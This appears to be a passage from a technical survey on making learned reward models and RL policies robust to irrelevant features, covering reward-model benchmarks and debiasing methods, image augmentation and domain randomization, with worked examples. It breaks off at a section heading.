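*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests ten leading reward models on edits that should not change which of two answers ranks higher. It starts from RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which each question comes with a better and a worse answer, and applies 28 kinds of edit, including paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and irrelevant text. A model passes if it still ranks the better answer first. The test compares rankings rather than scores because an edit can make an answer slightly worse without changing its meaning. Ten quotation marks around an answer might justify a lower score, but if both answers have them, the order should stay the same.

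Accuracy fell substantially, often below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's math questions, the correct solution always gives its result in a box, and the wrong one always gives it under the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats could lower a model's accuracy from more than 95% to 73%. Of the seven models that score each answer separately, the best on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits, so that benchmark may not show which model is best.

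To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues had Llama 3 70B paraphrase the training answers and penalized any difference between the two scores. If s is the score of answer y in the training data and ỹ is the paraphrase, the loss is

(R(y) − s)² + 10 (R(y) − R(ỹ))²

For example, if s is 3 and the model scores the original 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.7, the loss is 0.04 + 2.5 = 2.54, nearly all of it from the penalty. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat questions.

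| Training | Original answers | Edited answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 54.1% |
| Paraphrases as extra examples | 67.5% | 54.6% |
| Penalty for different scores | 66.4% | 57.7% |

The penalty roughly halved the drop, but about half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original answers. On safety questions, the model with the penalty did worse than the ordinary one before and after the edits.

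More encouragingly, training on paraphrases also helped with other edits. On the hard chat questions, the average drop from other edits shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points. The drop from paraphrasing itself barely changed (6.6 to 6.4 points), perhaps because some paraphrases alter the small details that separate a good answer from a bad one. Wu and colleagues checked a small number of paraphrases by hand but could not guarantee that paraphrasing preserved the meaning.

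### Crome: editing quality and adding ties

A penalty on paraphrases teaches a reward model only which changes to ignore. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to also teach it which changes matter, using a method called Crome. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs.

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists five attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy and relevance.
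2. It rewrites rejected answers to improve one attribute and preferred answers to make one worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version in each pair gets the label "preferred".
3. A program attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or is unsure about.
5. The reward model trains on the original and new pairs, about 3.5 times as many as at the start.

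The ties are included because edits that change an answer's quality also change surface features such as length. Suppose Gemini takes a good answer to "Why is the sky blue?" and makes it worse by removing the explanation. The worse answer is also shorter, so the pair could teach the reward model that length matters. If the question is changed to how to boil an egg, the same two answers are equally useless, and a model that rewards length would violate the tie by scoring the longer one higher.

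The loss adds the tie loss from the previous section to the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with equal weight. (The printed formula subtracts the tie loss, which would push tied answers apart. This is probably a slip.)

However, a reward model can satisfy every tie on unrelated questions and still reward length. Suppose the reward is relevance × (accuracy + length). Both answers to an unrelated question have zero relevance, so they tie at zero, but length still raises the score of any relevant answer.

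Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that keep the original question. Gemini made these by rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred one in quality but keep its original style. These ties did best on reWordBench, while ties with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Every kind of tie worked better than quality edits alone. The reWordBench result makes sense if ties on the original question are better at teaching a model to ignore style. But these ties depend on Gemini matching the quality exactly, which the team found it did not always do.

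The table shows accuracy for reward models that all started from the language model Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers from other questions to the training data.

| Reward model | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

The held-out pairs alone would not have given a developer a reason to choose Crome. Most of its gain over RRM on RewardBench came from safety questions, and it scored 3.3 points lower than RRM on the harder chat questions. Crome also beat RRM on average with two other starting models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B. A variant that reads both answers together and picks one had a larger gain, scoring 87.8% on RewardBench with Gemma-2-9B, compared with RRM's 82.5%.

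Some of the benefit may come from Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer good, since neither baseline learned from Gemini. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, did the editing, this variant's lead over RRM on reWordBench shrank from 8.0 to 3.2 points. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method adds something beyond the editor's knowledge. Comparing the method with a baseline that learned directly from Gemini's preferences would test this better.

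They also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers from a language model. When the reward models chose from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 45% of cases and the ordinary model's in 22%. On harmful requests, Crome's picks complied 39.4% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the ordinary model's. When Crome chose from two answers, its rate was 32.2%. Choosing from more answers made the picks less safe with all the reward models, so Crome reduced this problem but did not remove it.

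Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only slowly with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that every attribute is either present or absent, that edits are perfect, and that changing quality never changes a surface attribute. The last assumption rules out cases like the shortened answer about the sky, which the ties are meant to handle.

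### DynaCF: using edits to weight the original pairs

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses surface edits to identify training pairs to trust less. For each pair, a program edits only the preferred answer. It may remove bullet points and headings, cut repetition, shorten an answer that is much longer than the rejected one, or replace confident and flattering phrases with neutral ones.

The margin m is the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one, and m′ is the margin after an edit. The method computes two numbers for each edit:

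change = |m − m′|

flip = 1 if m′ < 0, and 0 otherwise

The pair's sensitivity is the average change plus μ times the average flip, where μ sets how much flips count. The pair's weight in the Bradley-Terry loss is 1 minus this sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1.

Suppose the original margin is 1.2, and removing the bullet points reduces it to −0.3. The margin changes by 1.5, and the model now scores the rejected answer higher, so the flip is 1. The sensitivity is at least 1.5, which sets the weight to its minimum of 0.1, and the model learns from this pair at a tenth of the normal rate. If the margin had fallen only to 0.9, the change would have been 0.3, with no flip, and the weight would have been 0.7.

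The program recomputes the weights throughout training, because a model may rely on bullet points at one stage and not at another. With Qwen3-4B as the starting model, ordinary training scored 69.0% on the RM-Bench benchmark. Weights computed once before training lowered the score to 66.4%, while continually updated weights raised it to 73.1%. The extra scoring increased the computation needed for training by about 12%.

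| Starting model | Training | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 91.3% | 41.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 90.3% | 49.8% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 87.5% |

In the hard comparisons, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. DynaCF produces large gains on these comparisons, but even with it the smaller model does no better than guessing, which would score 50%. Liu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the small gains on RewardBench are hard to interpret.

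Lowering weights also can't help if the shortcut works in every training pair. If all preferred answers had bullet points and all rejected answers lacked them, every pair would be about equally sensitive, and reducing all the weights together would only slow training. The method needs some pairs in which only the worse answer has the favored formatting, so that these pairs can gain influence as the others lose it.

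The flip indicator also reduces the weight of pairs that the model already ranked wrongly, even when the edit changes nothing, because it equals 1 whenever the edited margin is negative, regardless of the original margin. Some of these pairs may have wrong labels, and ignoring them would help, but others may be the difficult examples the model could learn most from. Counting a flip only when the original margin was positive would show how much of the gain comes from addressing shortcuts.

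Liu and colleagues also tried using the edited answers as training examples, with the edited preferred answer still labeled better than the rejected one. This lowered the RM-Bench score from 73.1% to 72.6% or 71.8%, depending on the weight of these examples. They never trained the model to give the original and edited answers equal scores, as Crome's ties do, so the result isn't evidence against those ties.

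### Separating the factors inside the representation

Two other methods need no edited answers. They try to split the reward model's representation into relevant and irrelevant parts, and compute the reward only from the relevant part.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CausalRM. A language model turns each question and answer into a long list of numbers, and an encoder turns this list into two shorter ones. The reward is computed from the first short list. A separate predictor learns to identify the preferred answer from the second, and training changes the encoder to make those predictions fail. A decoder must rebuild the long list from both short ones, and a penalty limits how much information each short list can hold.

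The method assumes that any feature that predicts preferences in the training data is relevant, but a spurious feature can predict them without being relevant. Suppose preferred answers often begin with "Sure, here is the response:". If the second list contained this phrase, the predictor would use it, and training would remove it from that list. Keeping the phrase in the first list would help predict preferences, and nothing in the objective distinguishes it from a relevant feature.

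Yang and colleagues tested almost exactly this case. They added the phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in training, and to 30% of each in testing. A model that chose the answer with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would be right on 80% of the training pairs. The ordinary model, when trained and tested without the added phrase, was right on only 70.6% of the test pairs, so the phrase was a very effective shortcut in training. Adding the phrase lowered the ordinary model's test accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by only 1.7.

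This is a good result, but the objective doesn't explain it. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information without splitting the representation, lost 4.0 points, so the limit on information may account for most of the improvement over the ordinary model.

On ordinary test pairs, CausalRM's advantage was smaller. With a reward model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it ranked 70.1% of math solutions correctly, compared with 68.3% for the best alternative. In dialogue, with Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 72.3% and 71.1%. The policies differed more, and accuracy on pairs was again a poor predictor of their quality. After reinforcement learning, the math model solved 74.0% of problems with CausalRM, 67.8% with the ordinary reward model and 48.0% with InfoRM, although InfoRM's accuracy on pairs was only 1.8 points below the ordinary model's.

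*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a program can provably recover the relevant factors. The paper includes one proof for a known source of bias and one for an unknown source.

In the first case, the designer supplies a measurement of the bias, such as the length of an answer. The relevant factors are then all those statistically independent of this measurement. The proof assumes that the factors determine the text and can in principle be recovered from it. It also assumes that any change in the measurement affects the spurious factors enough to reveal them. Two different values of the measurement can be enough.

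The weak point is the definition of "relevant". Thorough answers tend to be longer, so the method would treat thoroughness as spurious because it is not independent of length. A designer who removed everything related to length could remove part of what makes an answer good.

In the second case, the program uses differences between the people who provide the preferences. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of some of the factors, and the program looks for the factors that everyone uses. If one person's reward depends on factors 1 to 4 and another's on factors 3 to 5, the shared ones are 3 and 4. The shared factors are the relevant ones only if every person uses all the relevant factors and no spurious factor influences everyone. The program treats flattery as relevant if everyone is susceptible to it, and brevity as spurious if only some people care about it.

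The text experiments cover only the first case and use small, old language models, BERT and GPT-2. In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied the preferred answer in training. As the team made the phrase less reliable in testing, their method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In the other, shoe reviews that mentioned color were positive in training and those that mentioned size were negative. Their method's worst accuracy was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. In a test with artificial data, where the true factors were known, the learned factors matched them well but not perfectly (an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match). Ng and colleagues attribute the mismatch to limited data and imperfect training, so the guarantee doesn't fully carry over to a trained model.

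### Edits that change too much

Surface edits can accidentally remove information. DynaCF's program rejects an edited answer if its word overlap with the original is below 55% for ordinary text, 75% for code or 85% for math. Edited code and math must also keep all their numbers. But deleting "not" from "Do not take these two drugs together" keeps six of the seven words, an overlap of 86%. None of DynaCF's rules is meant to delete that word, but if one did, the edited answer would pass the check.

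Rewriting a response in neutral wording can also change its meaning. "This is definitely safe" and "this is probably safe" make different claims, and a reward model should be able to prefer whichever is correct. If an edit removes that difference and the margin changes, DynaCF treats the change as reliance on a shortcut even though it is justified.

Language models make more natural edits than rules do, but their mistakes are harder to predict. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewriting also made text more formal or removed its formatting codes. If every improved answer is also more formal, the reward model can learn to prefer formality. The team chose ties on unrelated questions partly because they avoid a second round of rewriting.

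### When brevity or tone is part of quality

None of these methods involves asking the people whose preferences the model is learning what they consider irrelevant. In Crome, Gemini lists the attributes that matter, and any attribute not on the list is treated as spurious. The UltraFeedback preferences used in Crome's experiments also come from an AI model, so the experiments involve hardly any human judgment about what matters. DynaCF's designers chose length, formatting, verbosity and tone as the irrelevant attributes, and CausalRM relies on whatever predicts the training labels.

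These choices are reasonable for many questions but can be wrong for a particular person. Someone who listens to answers while driving may want two sentences and no lists. Someone who has just received a frightening diagnosis may care a lot about tone. If this person prefers a kind answer to a blunt one, and the preference disappears when the wording is made neutral, DynaCF gives their judgment less weight because it depended on tone.

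Pooling people's preferences can hide such differences. Suppose half of users choose the short version of an answer 73% of the time, and the other half choose the long version equally often. Overall, each version wins 50% of the time. A single reward fits this perfectly by giving both versions the same score, as it would if nobody cared about length.

A more detailed representation can't solve this problem by itself. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three answers where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability two thirds. This can happen when three equally large groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB. A representation that merges A and C can't express the preference between them. Separating all three answers fixes that, but no single set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

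Dong and colleagues split the total error into a part caused by merging answers and a part caused by disagreement. They show that lower bounds on the two parts move in opposite directions as the representation becomes more detailed. In their experiments, which include ratings of jokes and sushi, a representation of intermediate size often had the lowest total error. But a reward built on a more detailed representation can always give the same scores as one built on a coarser version. So with enough data and a flexible reward, extra detail can't make the best possible fit worse. In the example with three answers, extra detail only moves the error from one part to the other.

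Serving both kinds of user requires either separate rewards or one reward that takes the user into account. In either case, the representation must still contain length and tone. Training a shared model to ignore these properties would remove information that the rewards depend on.

A system could instead ask users about the edits, as Peng and colleagues did with robot scenes. It could start with the edits that change DynaCF's margins most.

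## Augmenting observations so that a policy ignores chosen changes

A designer who already knows that a change shouldn't matter can build this into training without asking anyone. The usual method is data augmentation, which alters the images a robot learns from and keeps the training targets the same. For example, a program might recolor a camera image of the coffee table and train the robot to give each action the same value as before. Peng and colleagues did something similar for properties that a user had ruled out, but here the designer picks the alterations. Most of this work uses augmentation to train a policy on a known reward, but it can also be used to learn a reward.

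### When the target can stay the same

Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, state the condition that makes this sound. A transformation f must leave the value of every action unchanged:

Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a) for every state s, action a and setting ν

Here Q(s, a) is the Q-value, or expected future reward, of taking action a in state s, and ν is the transformation's random setting, such as how many pixels it shifts the image.

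Suppose a robot must move a mug left, away from a laptop on its right. Shifting the image by a few pixels moves the mug, the laptop and the arm together, so moving left is still as good an action. Mirroring the image puts the laptop on the mug's left, so the same action would appear to cause a collision. Image classifiers can train on mirrored photographs because mirroring a photograph of a cat doesn't change its label, but Kostrikov and colleagues warn that many such transformations would change the reward in a control task.

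The condition also applies across time. Many agents receive several consecutive frames at once so they can detect motion. If a program shifted each frame differently, a robot standing still would appear to move, so the program has to alter all the frames the same way.

### Altered images and averaged targets

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced the simplest method, RAD, which alters each image before the learning algorithm receives it and changes nothing else. The team tried ten transformations, including cropping, rotation, grayscale and color jitter, which adds random noise to an image's hue, saturation and brightness.

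Kostrikov and colleagues' method, DrQ, shifts images by up to four pixels and averages over several shifts. Algorithms that learn Q-values build a target for each action from the reward it earned plus the estimated value of the next state. DrQ averages that estimate over K altered copies of the next image s′:

y = r + γ × (1/K) Σ Q(f(s′, νₖ), a′ₖ)

It then reduces the average squared error over M altered copies of the current image:

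loss = (1/M) Σ (Q(f(s, νₘ), a) − y)²

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose r = 1, γ = 0.9 and K = M = 2, and the network assigns values of 4 and 6 to the two copies of the next image. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, whereas a single copy would have given 4.6 or 6.4. If the network assigns values of 5.0 and 5.7 to the two copies of the current image, the squared errors are 0.25 and 0.04, and the loss is their mean, 0.145. Both copies have the same target, so training moves their values closer together. With K = M = 1, DrQ is almost the same as RAD.

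Small shifts reduced overfitting by a surprisingly large amount. Larger image networks learned worse policies without the shifts, but networks of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters did about equally well once they were added.

### Matching two views of one observation

Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, apply augmentation to the representation instead of the values. Their program takes two random crops of each observation and trains the network to match them to each other among crops of other observations. If q represents one crop, k₊ its partner and kᵢ the crops from elsewhere, then

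loss = −log [exp(qᵀWk₊) / (exp(qᵀWk₊) + Σ exp(qᵀWkᵢ))]

where qᵀWk scores how well two crops match and W is a learned table of weights. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign.) If the partner scores 3 and two other crops score 1 and 0, the fraction is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17.

Training a network to match crops resembles training it on odd-one-out answers, except that the program supplies the answers. Two crops of the same observation always count as alike, and a crop of another observation is always the odd one out. But the network can lower its loss by using anything that distinguishes observations, whether or not it affects the reward. For example, if table color varies between recordings and cropping leaves it intact, the network can easily match crops by color.

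Laskin and colleagues compared RAD and CURL on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks with a maximum score of 1,000. The table shows average scores over ten runs after 100,000 and 500,000 simulator steps. All four rows use the same basic learning algorithm.

| Input and method | Walking, 100,000 | Walking, 500,000 | Running, 100,000 | Running, 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
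| Images, no augmentation | 127 | 42 | 130 | 197 |
| Images, CURL | 403 | 902 | 299 | 518 |
| Images, RAD | 504 | 918 | 447 | 728 |
| Exact positions and velocities | 891 | 948 | 616 | 795 |

These results were striking in 2020 because a few lines of image processing nearly closed the gap between learning from images and learning from exact measurements. In Kostrikov and colleagues' own experiments, DrQ scored 612 and 921 for walking and 344 and 660 for running. Comparing these scores with RAD's is risky because the learner with exact measurements scored 604 for walking after 100,000 steps in one paper and 891 in the other.

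The agents in these experiments were trained and tested in the same environment, so the scores show that augmentation speeds up learning, but not that the agents ignore colors or backgrounds they have never seen.

### Penalizing changes in the policy and value

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues found in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that simply altering the images can break PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. PPO records the actions its policy takes and reuses each recorded action for several updates. It weights each action by the probability the current policy gives it, divided by the probability the policy gave it when the agent took it. Before the first update the policy hasn't changed, so this ratio should be 1. But suppose the policy took "left" with probability 0.5 and gives it only 0.1 on a recolored copy of the image. The ratio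 is then 0.2, as if the policy had changed.

Their method, DrAC, leaves PPO's own calculation on the original images and uses the altered images only in two penalties:

G_π = Σ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / π(a | f(s, ν))]

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s, ν)))²

objective = PPO's objective − α (G_π + G_V)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected future reward from s. If the policy chooses left and right with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 on the original image, and 0.6 and 0.4 on the altered one, the policy penalty is 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4) = 0.09. If the values are 5.0 and 4.5, the value penalty is 0.25. With α = 0.1, which worked best in the team's tests, the two penalties together subtract 0.034 from the objective.

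The team tested DrAC on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games whose levels a program generates. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. With ordinary PPO's score set to 100, DrAC averaged 138 on new levels and RAD 131, each with the best transformation for each game. The reported standard deviations are about 10, so if they describe variation between the ten training runs, the difference between DrAC and RAD could easily be due to chance. The penalties mattered more for drastic transformations. With grayscale or random recoloring, RAD did far worse than ordinary PPO on three games, while DrAC did at least as well as PPO.

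Raileanu and colleagues also replaced the background of game images and measured how much the agents' action probabilities changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average change was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for DrAC with automatically chosen transformations. Augmentation therefore reduced the agents' dependence on the background, by about a third in the case of DrAC.

### Why strong alterations destabilize training

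*Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) identifies two problems with strongly altering observations in methods that learn Q-values.

One problem is that the targets become erratic. In the earlier example, suppose the network assigns a value of 5 to the unaltered next image but values of 2 and 8 to two recolored copies. The target for the same action is then 2.8 or 8.2, depending on which copy the program draws. The two copies should have the same value if the soundness condition holds, but a network in training hasn't yet learned to give them the same value. Later targets build on the network's estimates, so the errors can spread.

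The other problem is that altered images can dominate training so much that the network fails to learn good values even for the originals. SVEA, the team's method, addresses both problems. It computes the target y from the unaltered next image and trains on the original and altered versions of the current image together:

loss = ½ (Q(s, a) − y)² + ½ (Q(f(s, ν), a) − y)²

The policy itself trains only on unaltered images. It still benefits from the altered ones because it shares its image-processing layers with the Q-network.

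Hansen and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm. They altered the images with random convolution, which passes an image through a random filter that changes its colors. They trained the agents in one scene and tested them in 25 others with different colors, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions.

| Method | Reaching, training scene | Reaching, new scenes | Pushing, training scene | Pushing, new scenes |
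|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ (small shifts only) | 100% | 60% | 76% | 26% |
| DrQ with random recoloring | 59% | 77% | 13% | 12% |
| SVEA with random recoloring | 100% | 89% | 72% | 48% |

Adding recoloring to DrQ severely hurt its performance on the pushing task, whereas SVEA benefited from the same recoloring. Even so, the robot trained with SVEA failed more than half of its pushes in new scenes. Results also depended on the type of alteration. In a walking task with randomly changed colors, recoloring raised the test score from 520 to 760. With videos playing in the background, recoloring lowered the score from DrQ's 682 to 612, while blending other images into the observation raised it to 819.

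### The red key

None of these methods can detect whether the designer has picked a sound transformation. Suppose a room contains a gray door, a red key and a cyan key, and only the red key opens the door. Red and cyan are opposite on the color wheel, so a color jitter that rotates every hue by 180 degrees swaps them. An image with the red key on the left becomes identical to one with the red key on the right. The best action is to take the left key in the first image and the right key in the second, so the transformation violates the soundness condition.

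An agent that can't use color has to guess. If both arrangements are equally common and opening the door earns a reward of 1, how much reward the agent loses depends on the penalty for a mistake.

| Result of taking the wrong key | Reward with color | Expected reward when guessing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The episode ends with no reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The episode ends with a penalty of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
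| Fetching the other key takes 10 more steps, each reducing the reward by 5% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The agent may also come to rely on a spurious feature in place of the one it lost. If the red key is on the left in 70% of training levels, an agent that can't use color does best by always going left. It succeeds 70% of the time in training but only half the time in a building where the red key is equally likely to be on either side.

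The harm from the jitter depends on the method. Suppose the wrong key ends the episode with no reward, and the jitter swaps the colors half the time. If every training image goes through the jitter, then when an image shows the red key on the left, the target for "take the left key" is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so the network learns a value of 0.5 for both keys. With SVEA, unaltered images get half the weight, and their targets are always correct. The network would learn values of 0.75 for the correct key and 0.25 for the other, so the agent would still choose correctly, but with a smaller margin for error.

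Small changes to the task can make the same jitter harmless. If the door is colored and opens with the key of the same color, rotating every hue by 180 degrees leaves them matching. A designer therefore has to know the rule that determines the reward, not just whether the task involves color.

Color jitter lowered scores in some of Laskin and colleagues' experiments. On new levels of the Procgen game BigFish, agents trained on 200 levels scored 1.5 with jitter, 4.3 without augmentation, and 6.7 with cropping. The team didn't investigate whether the jitter hid something the agent needed or only made learning harder.

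### Choosing the transformation by measured reward

Intuition is a poor guide to which transformation will help. Raileanu and colleagues point out that the games Ninja and Jumper look similar, but color jitter worked best in one and random convolution in the other. They therefore had an algorithm choose among eight transformations during training. Before each update, it picks the transformation f with the highest score:

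score(f) = average recent return after using f + c √(log t / N(f))

The return is the total reward the agent earns in an episode, t is the number of updates so far, N(f) is the number of times the algorithm has used f, and c sets how much the algorithm experiments. The average covers only the last ten uses of f because old returns become outdated as the agent improves.

For example, suppose c = 0.1 and, after 100 updates, cropping has an average return of 5.00 over 80 uses and jitter has 4.95 over 4 uses. Their scores are 5.02 and 5.06, so the algorithm tries jitter again despite its lower average. The table compares this rule with others on new Procgen levels.

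| How DrAC's transformation was chosen | Average score (PPO = 100) |
|---|---|
| At random before each update | 103 |
| Cropping in every game | 133 |
| Best transformation for each game | 138 |
| Measured return | 140 |

The automatic rule did as well as the best fixed choice, even though the rule used only returns from training and the team had identified the best choices using the test levels. However, cropping everywhere produced most of the gain, and the gap between it and the automatic rule could be due to chance. Two more complicated approaches, which trained a second network to select or design the transformation, scored 105 and 101. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise concluded that such approaches had not yet produced promising results.

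The rule optimizes the reward that the agent earns in its training levels and doesn't directly measure invariance or performance in new levels. If a background color happened to reveal where the enemies were in the training levels, hiding it would lower that reward, and the rule would tend not to select the transformation that the designer wanted.

A reward measure is still necessary because images alone can't show which changes matter. A picture of two colored keys looks the same whether the door needs the red one or accepts either. But a reward learned from people can be wrong. If it incorrectly gives red tables higher scores, an agent that ignores table color will score lower, and the rule will favor transformations that keep the color visible. It would be better to choose transformations using new preference answers about the resulting behavior, though collecting those answers for every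 candidate would be expensive.

### Cropping the clips in preference queries

Augmentation can also produce more training data from each preference answer. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) cuts a shorter clip from each of the two clips a person compared and keeps the person's answer. The shorter clips start at random points, which can differ, but they have equal lengths because the Bradley-Terry model adds up the reward of every step. The method also labels new pairs without asking a person when its reward model predicts which clip is better with at least 99% confidence (99.9% in some tasks).

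In a simulated task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF matched a policy trained on the true reward after 400 answers, while PEBBLE, the method it extends, needed 2,500. The answers came from a program that applied the true reward without errors. In a walking task with 100 answers, cropping improved learning both with and without the automatic labels. Cropping also worked better than multiplying the state by a random factor. Adding random noise to the state made learning worse.

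Cropping works only if the person's preference would stay the same for the shorter clips. This is plausible for walking, where one second is much like another, but not when the preference depends on a single moment. Suppose a robot carries a mug in two ten-step clips. In clip A, it moves slowly and earns 0.1 per step, for a total of 1. In clip B, it moves faster and earns 0.3 per step for nine steps, then spills the coffee and loses 5, for a total of −2.3. A person prefers A. If the program keeps only eight consecutive steps of each clip, two of the three possible crops of B leave out the spill. B then totals 2.4 and A 0.8, but A is still labeled as better. A designer could reduce this problem by asking people to mark the moment that decided their answer and keeping it in every crop.

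Neither part of SURF addresses spurious features. If the better clips all show a red table, so do their shorter versions. The automatic labels could make the problem worse, because a reward model that ranks clips by table color may do so with high confidence and will then train on those rankings.

More recent work applies augmentation to the reward itself. In 2025, Hwang and colleagues used a penalty for robot states, and Wu and colleagues used one for paraphrased text. Both closely resemble DrAC's value penalty, with the reward in place of the value. For robot images, edits made with generative models cover far more changes than crops and color jitter do, but they can more easily break the soundness condition. For example, Majumdar and colleagues' edits to the table's height change which actions are right.

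## Randomizing the simulator

Image augmentation, as *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) describes it, can only change an observation after the simulator has produced it. Domain randomization changes the simulator itself, including things that no image filter can alter, such as friction or where an object stands. A program draws new settings throughout training, and the policy learns to do well on average:

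average return = Σ p(ξ) J(π, ξ)

Here ξ is one combination of settings, p(ξ) is how often the program draws it, and J(π, ξ) is the total reward that policy π earns under those settings. Robotics researchers use this method because no simulator matches the real world exactly. They hope a policy trained on enough variations will also work in the real world, as if it were another variation.

### Varying appearance and varying physics

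Visual randomization varies colors, textures and lighting. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes each image as o(x, e), where x is relevant, such as an object's position, and e is irrelevant, such as its texture. If the simulator draws e independently of x, and the right answer doesn't depend on e, training on these images favors predictions that are invariant to e.

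Randomizing physics has a different effect, because the right action usually depends on the physics. Suppose a mug slips out of a robot's gripper above a certain speed, which depends on friction that the robot can't see. A policy that reacts only to the current image has to choose one speed for all mugs. A policy with memory can start slowly, detect small slips and adjust its speed. The result is the same for different mugs, a delivered mug, but the policy is not invariant to friction because it moves differently with each one. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) reports that policies with memory have adapted well in many earlier projects.

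### Random textures and a real table

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks only on crude simulated images to locate eight geometric objects on a table. Their program gave every surface a random color, gradient or checker pattern. It also varied the lights, moved the camera within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box and added up to ten irrelevant objects.

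On 480 photographs of a real table, the networks were off by about 1.5 cm on average. A robot using two of the best ones picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Performance fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures. When the training images had no irrelevant objects, the average error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

Because every object had random colors, the networks had to rely on shape and size. This helped them find an object among others of the same color, but a robot trained this way could not pick out the blue mug for someone who wanted it.

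### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at OpenAI trained a policy to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with a humanoid robot hand. A standard program chose the turns, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube.

Their method, automatic domain randomization (ADR), widens the ranges as the policy improves. Training starts with a single setting for each parameter, based on measurements of the real hand where possible. The program then repeatedly fixes one parameter at the edge of its range, draws the others at random and tests the policy. It extends the range slightly if average performance at that edge is above an upper threshold, and shrinks it if performance is below a lower threshold.

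The team ran each policy ten times on the real hand. A full scramble took 43 successful moves, counting both face turns and flips of the whole cube.

| Training | Average successful moves | Completed half the scramble | Completed the full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, several months at larger scale | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |

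Only the first two rows compare the methods fairly, so much of the improvement to 26.8 may come from longer training. The best policy also relied on sensors inside the cube to track its faces. With cameras alone, it averaged 12.8 moves and never completed the scramble.

The evidence for ADR is stronger on an easier task, turning a plain block. After equal training, ADR averaged 13.3 successes on this task, while hand-set ranges averaged 2.7. However, OpenAI's earlier policy with hand-set ranges had averaged 18.8 on the hardware the team had tuned it for. ADR's main benefit may therefore be avoiding this tuning.

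Visual randomization was essential for the camera system. Without it, the network's error in estimating the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation but 129° on real images. With it, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

Akkaya and colleagues tested whether the policy used its memory to work out the physics. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. Part of this difference came from awkward starting positions. But flips also slowed down, then sped up again, when the team erased the memory or changed the physics partway through a trial. A small network was trained to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, and its accuracy rose from chance at the start of a trial to over 80% after a few seconds.

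### Choosing the ranges

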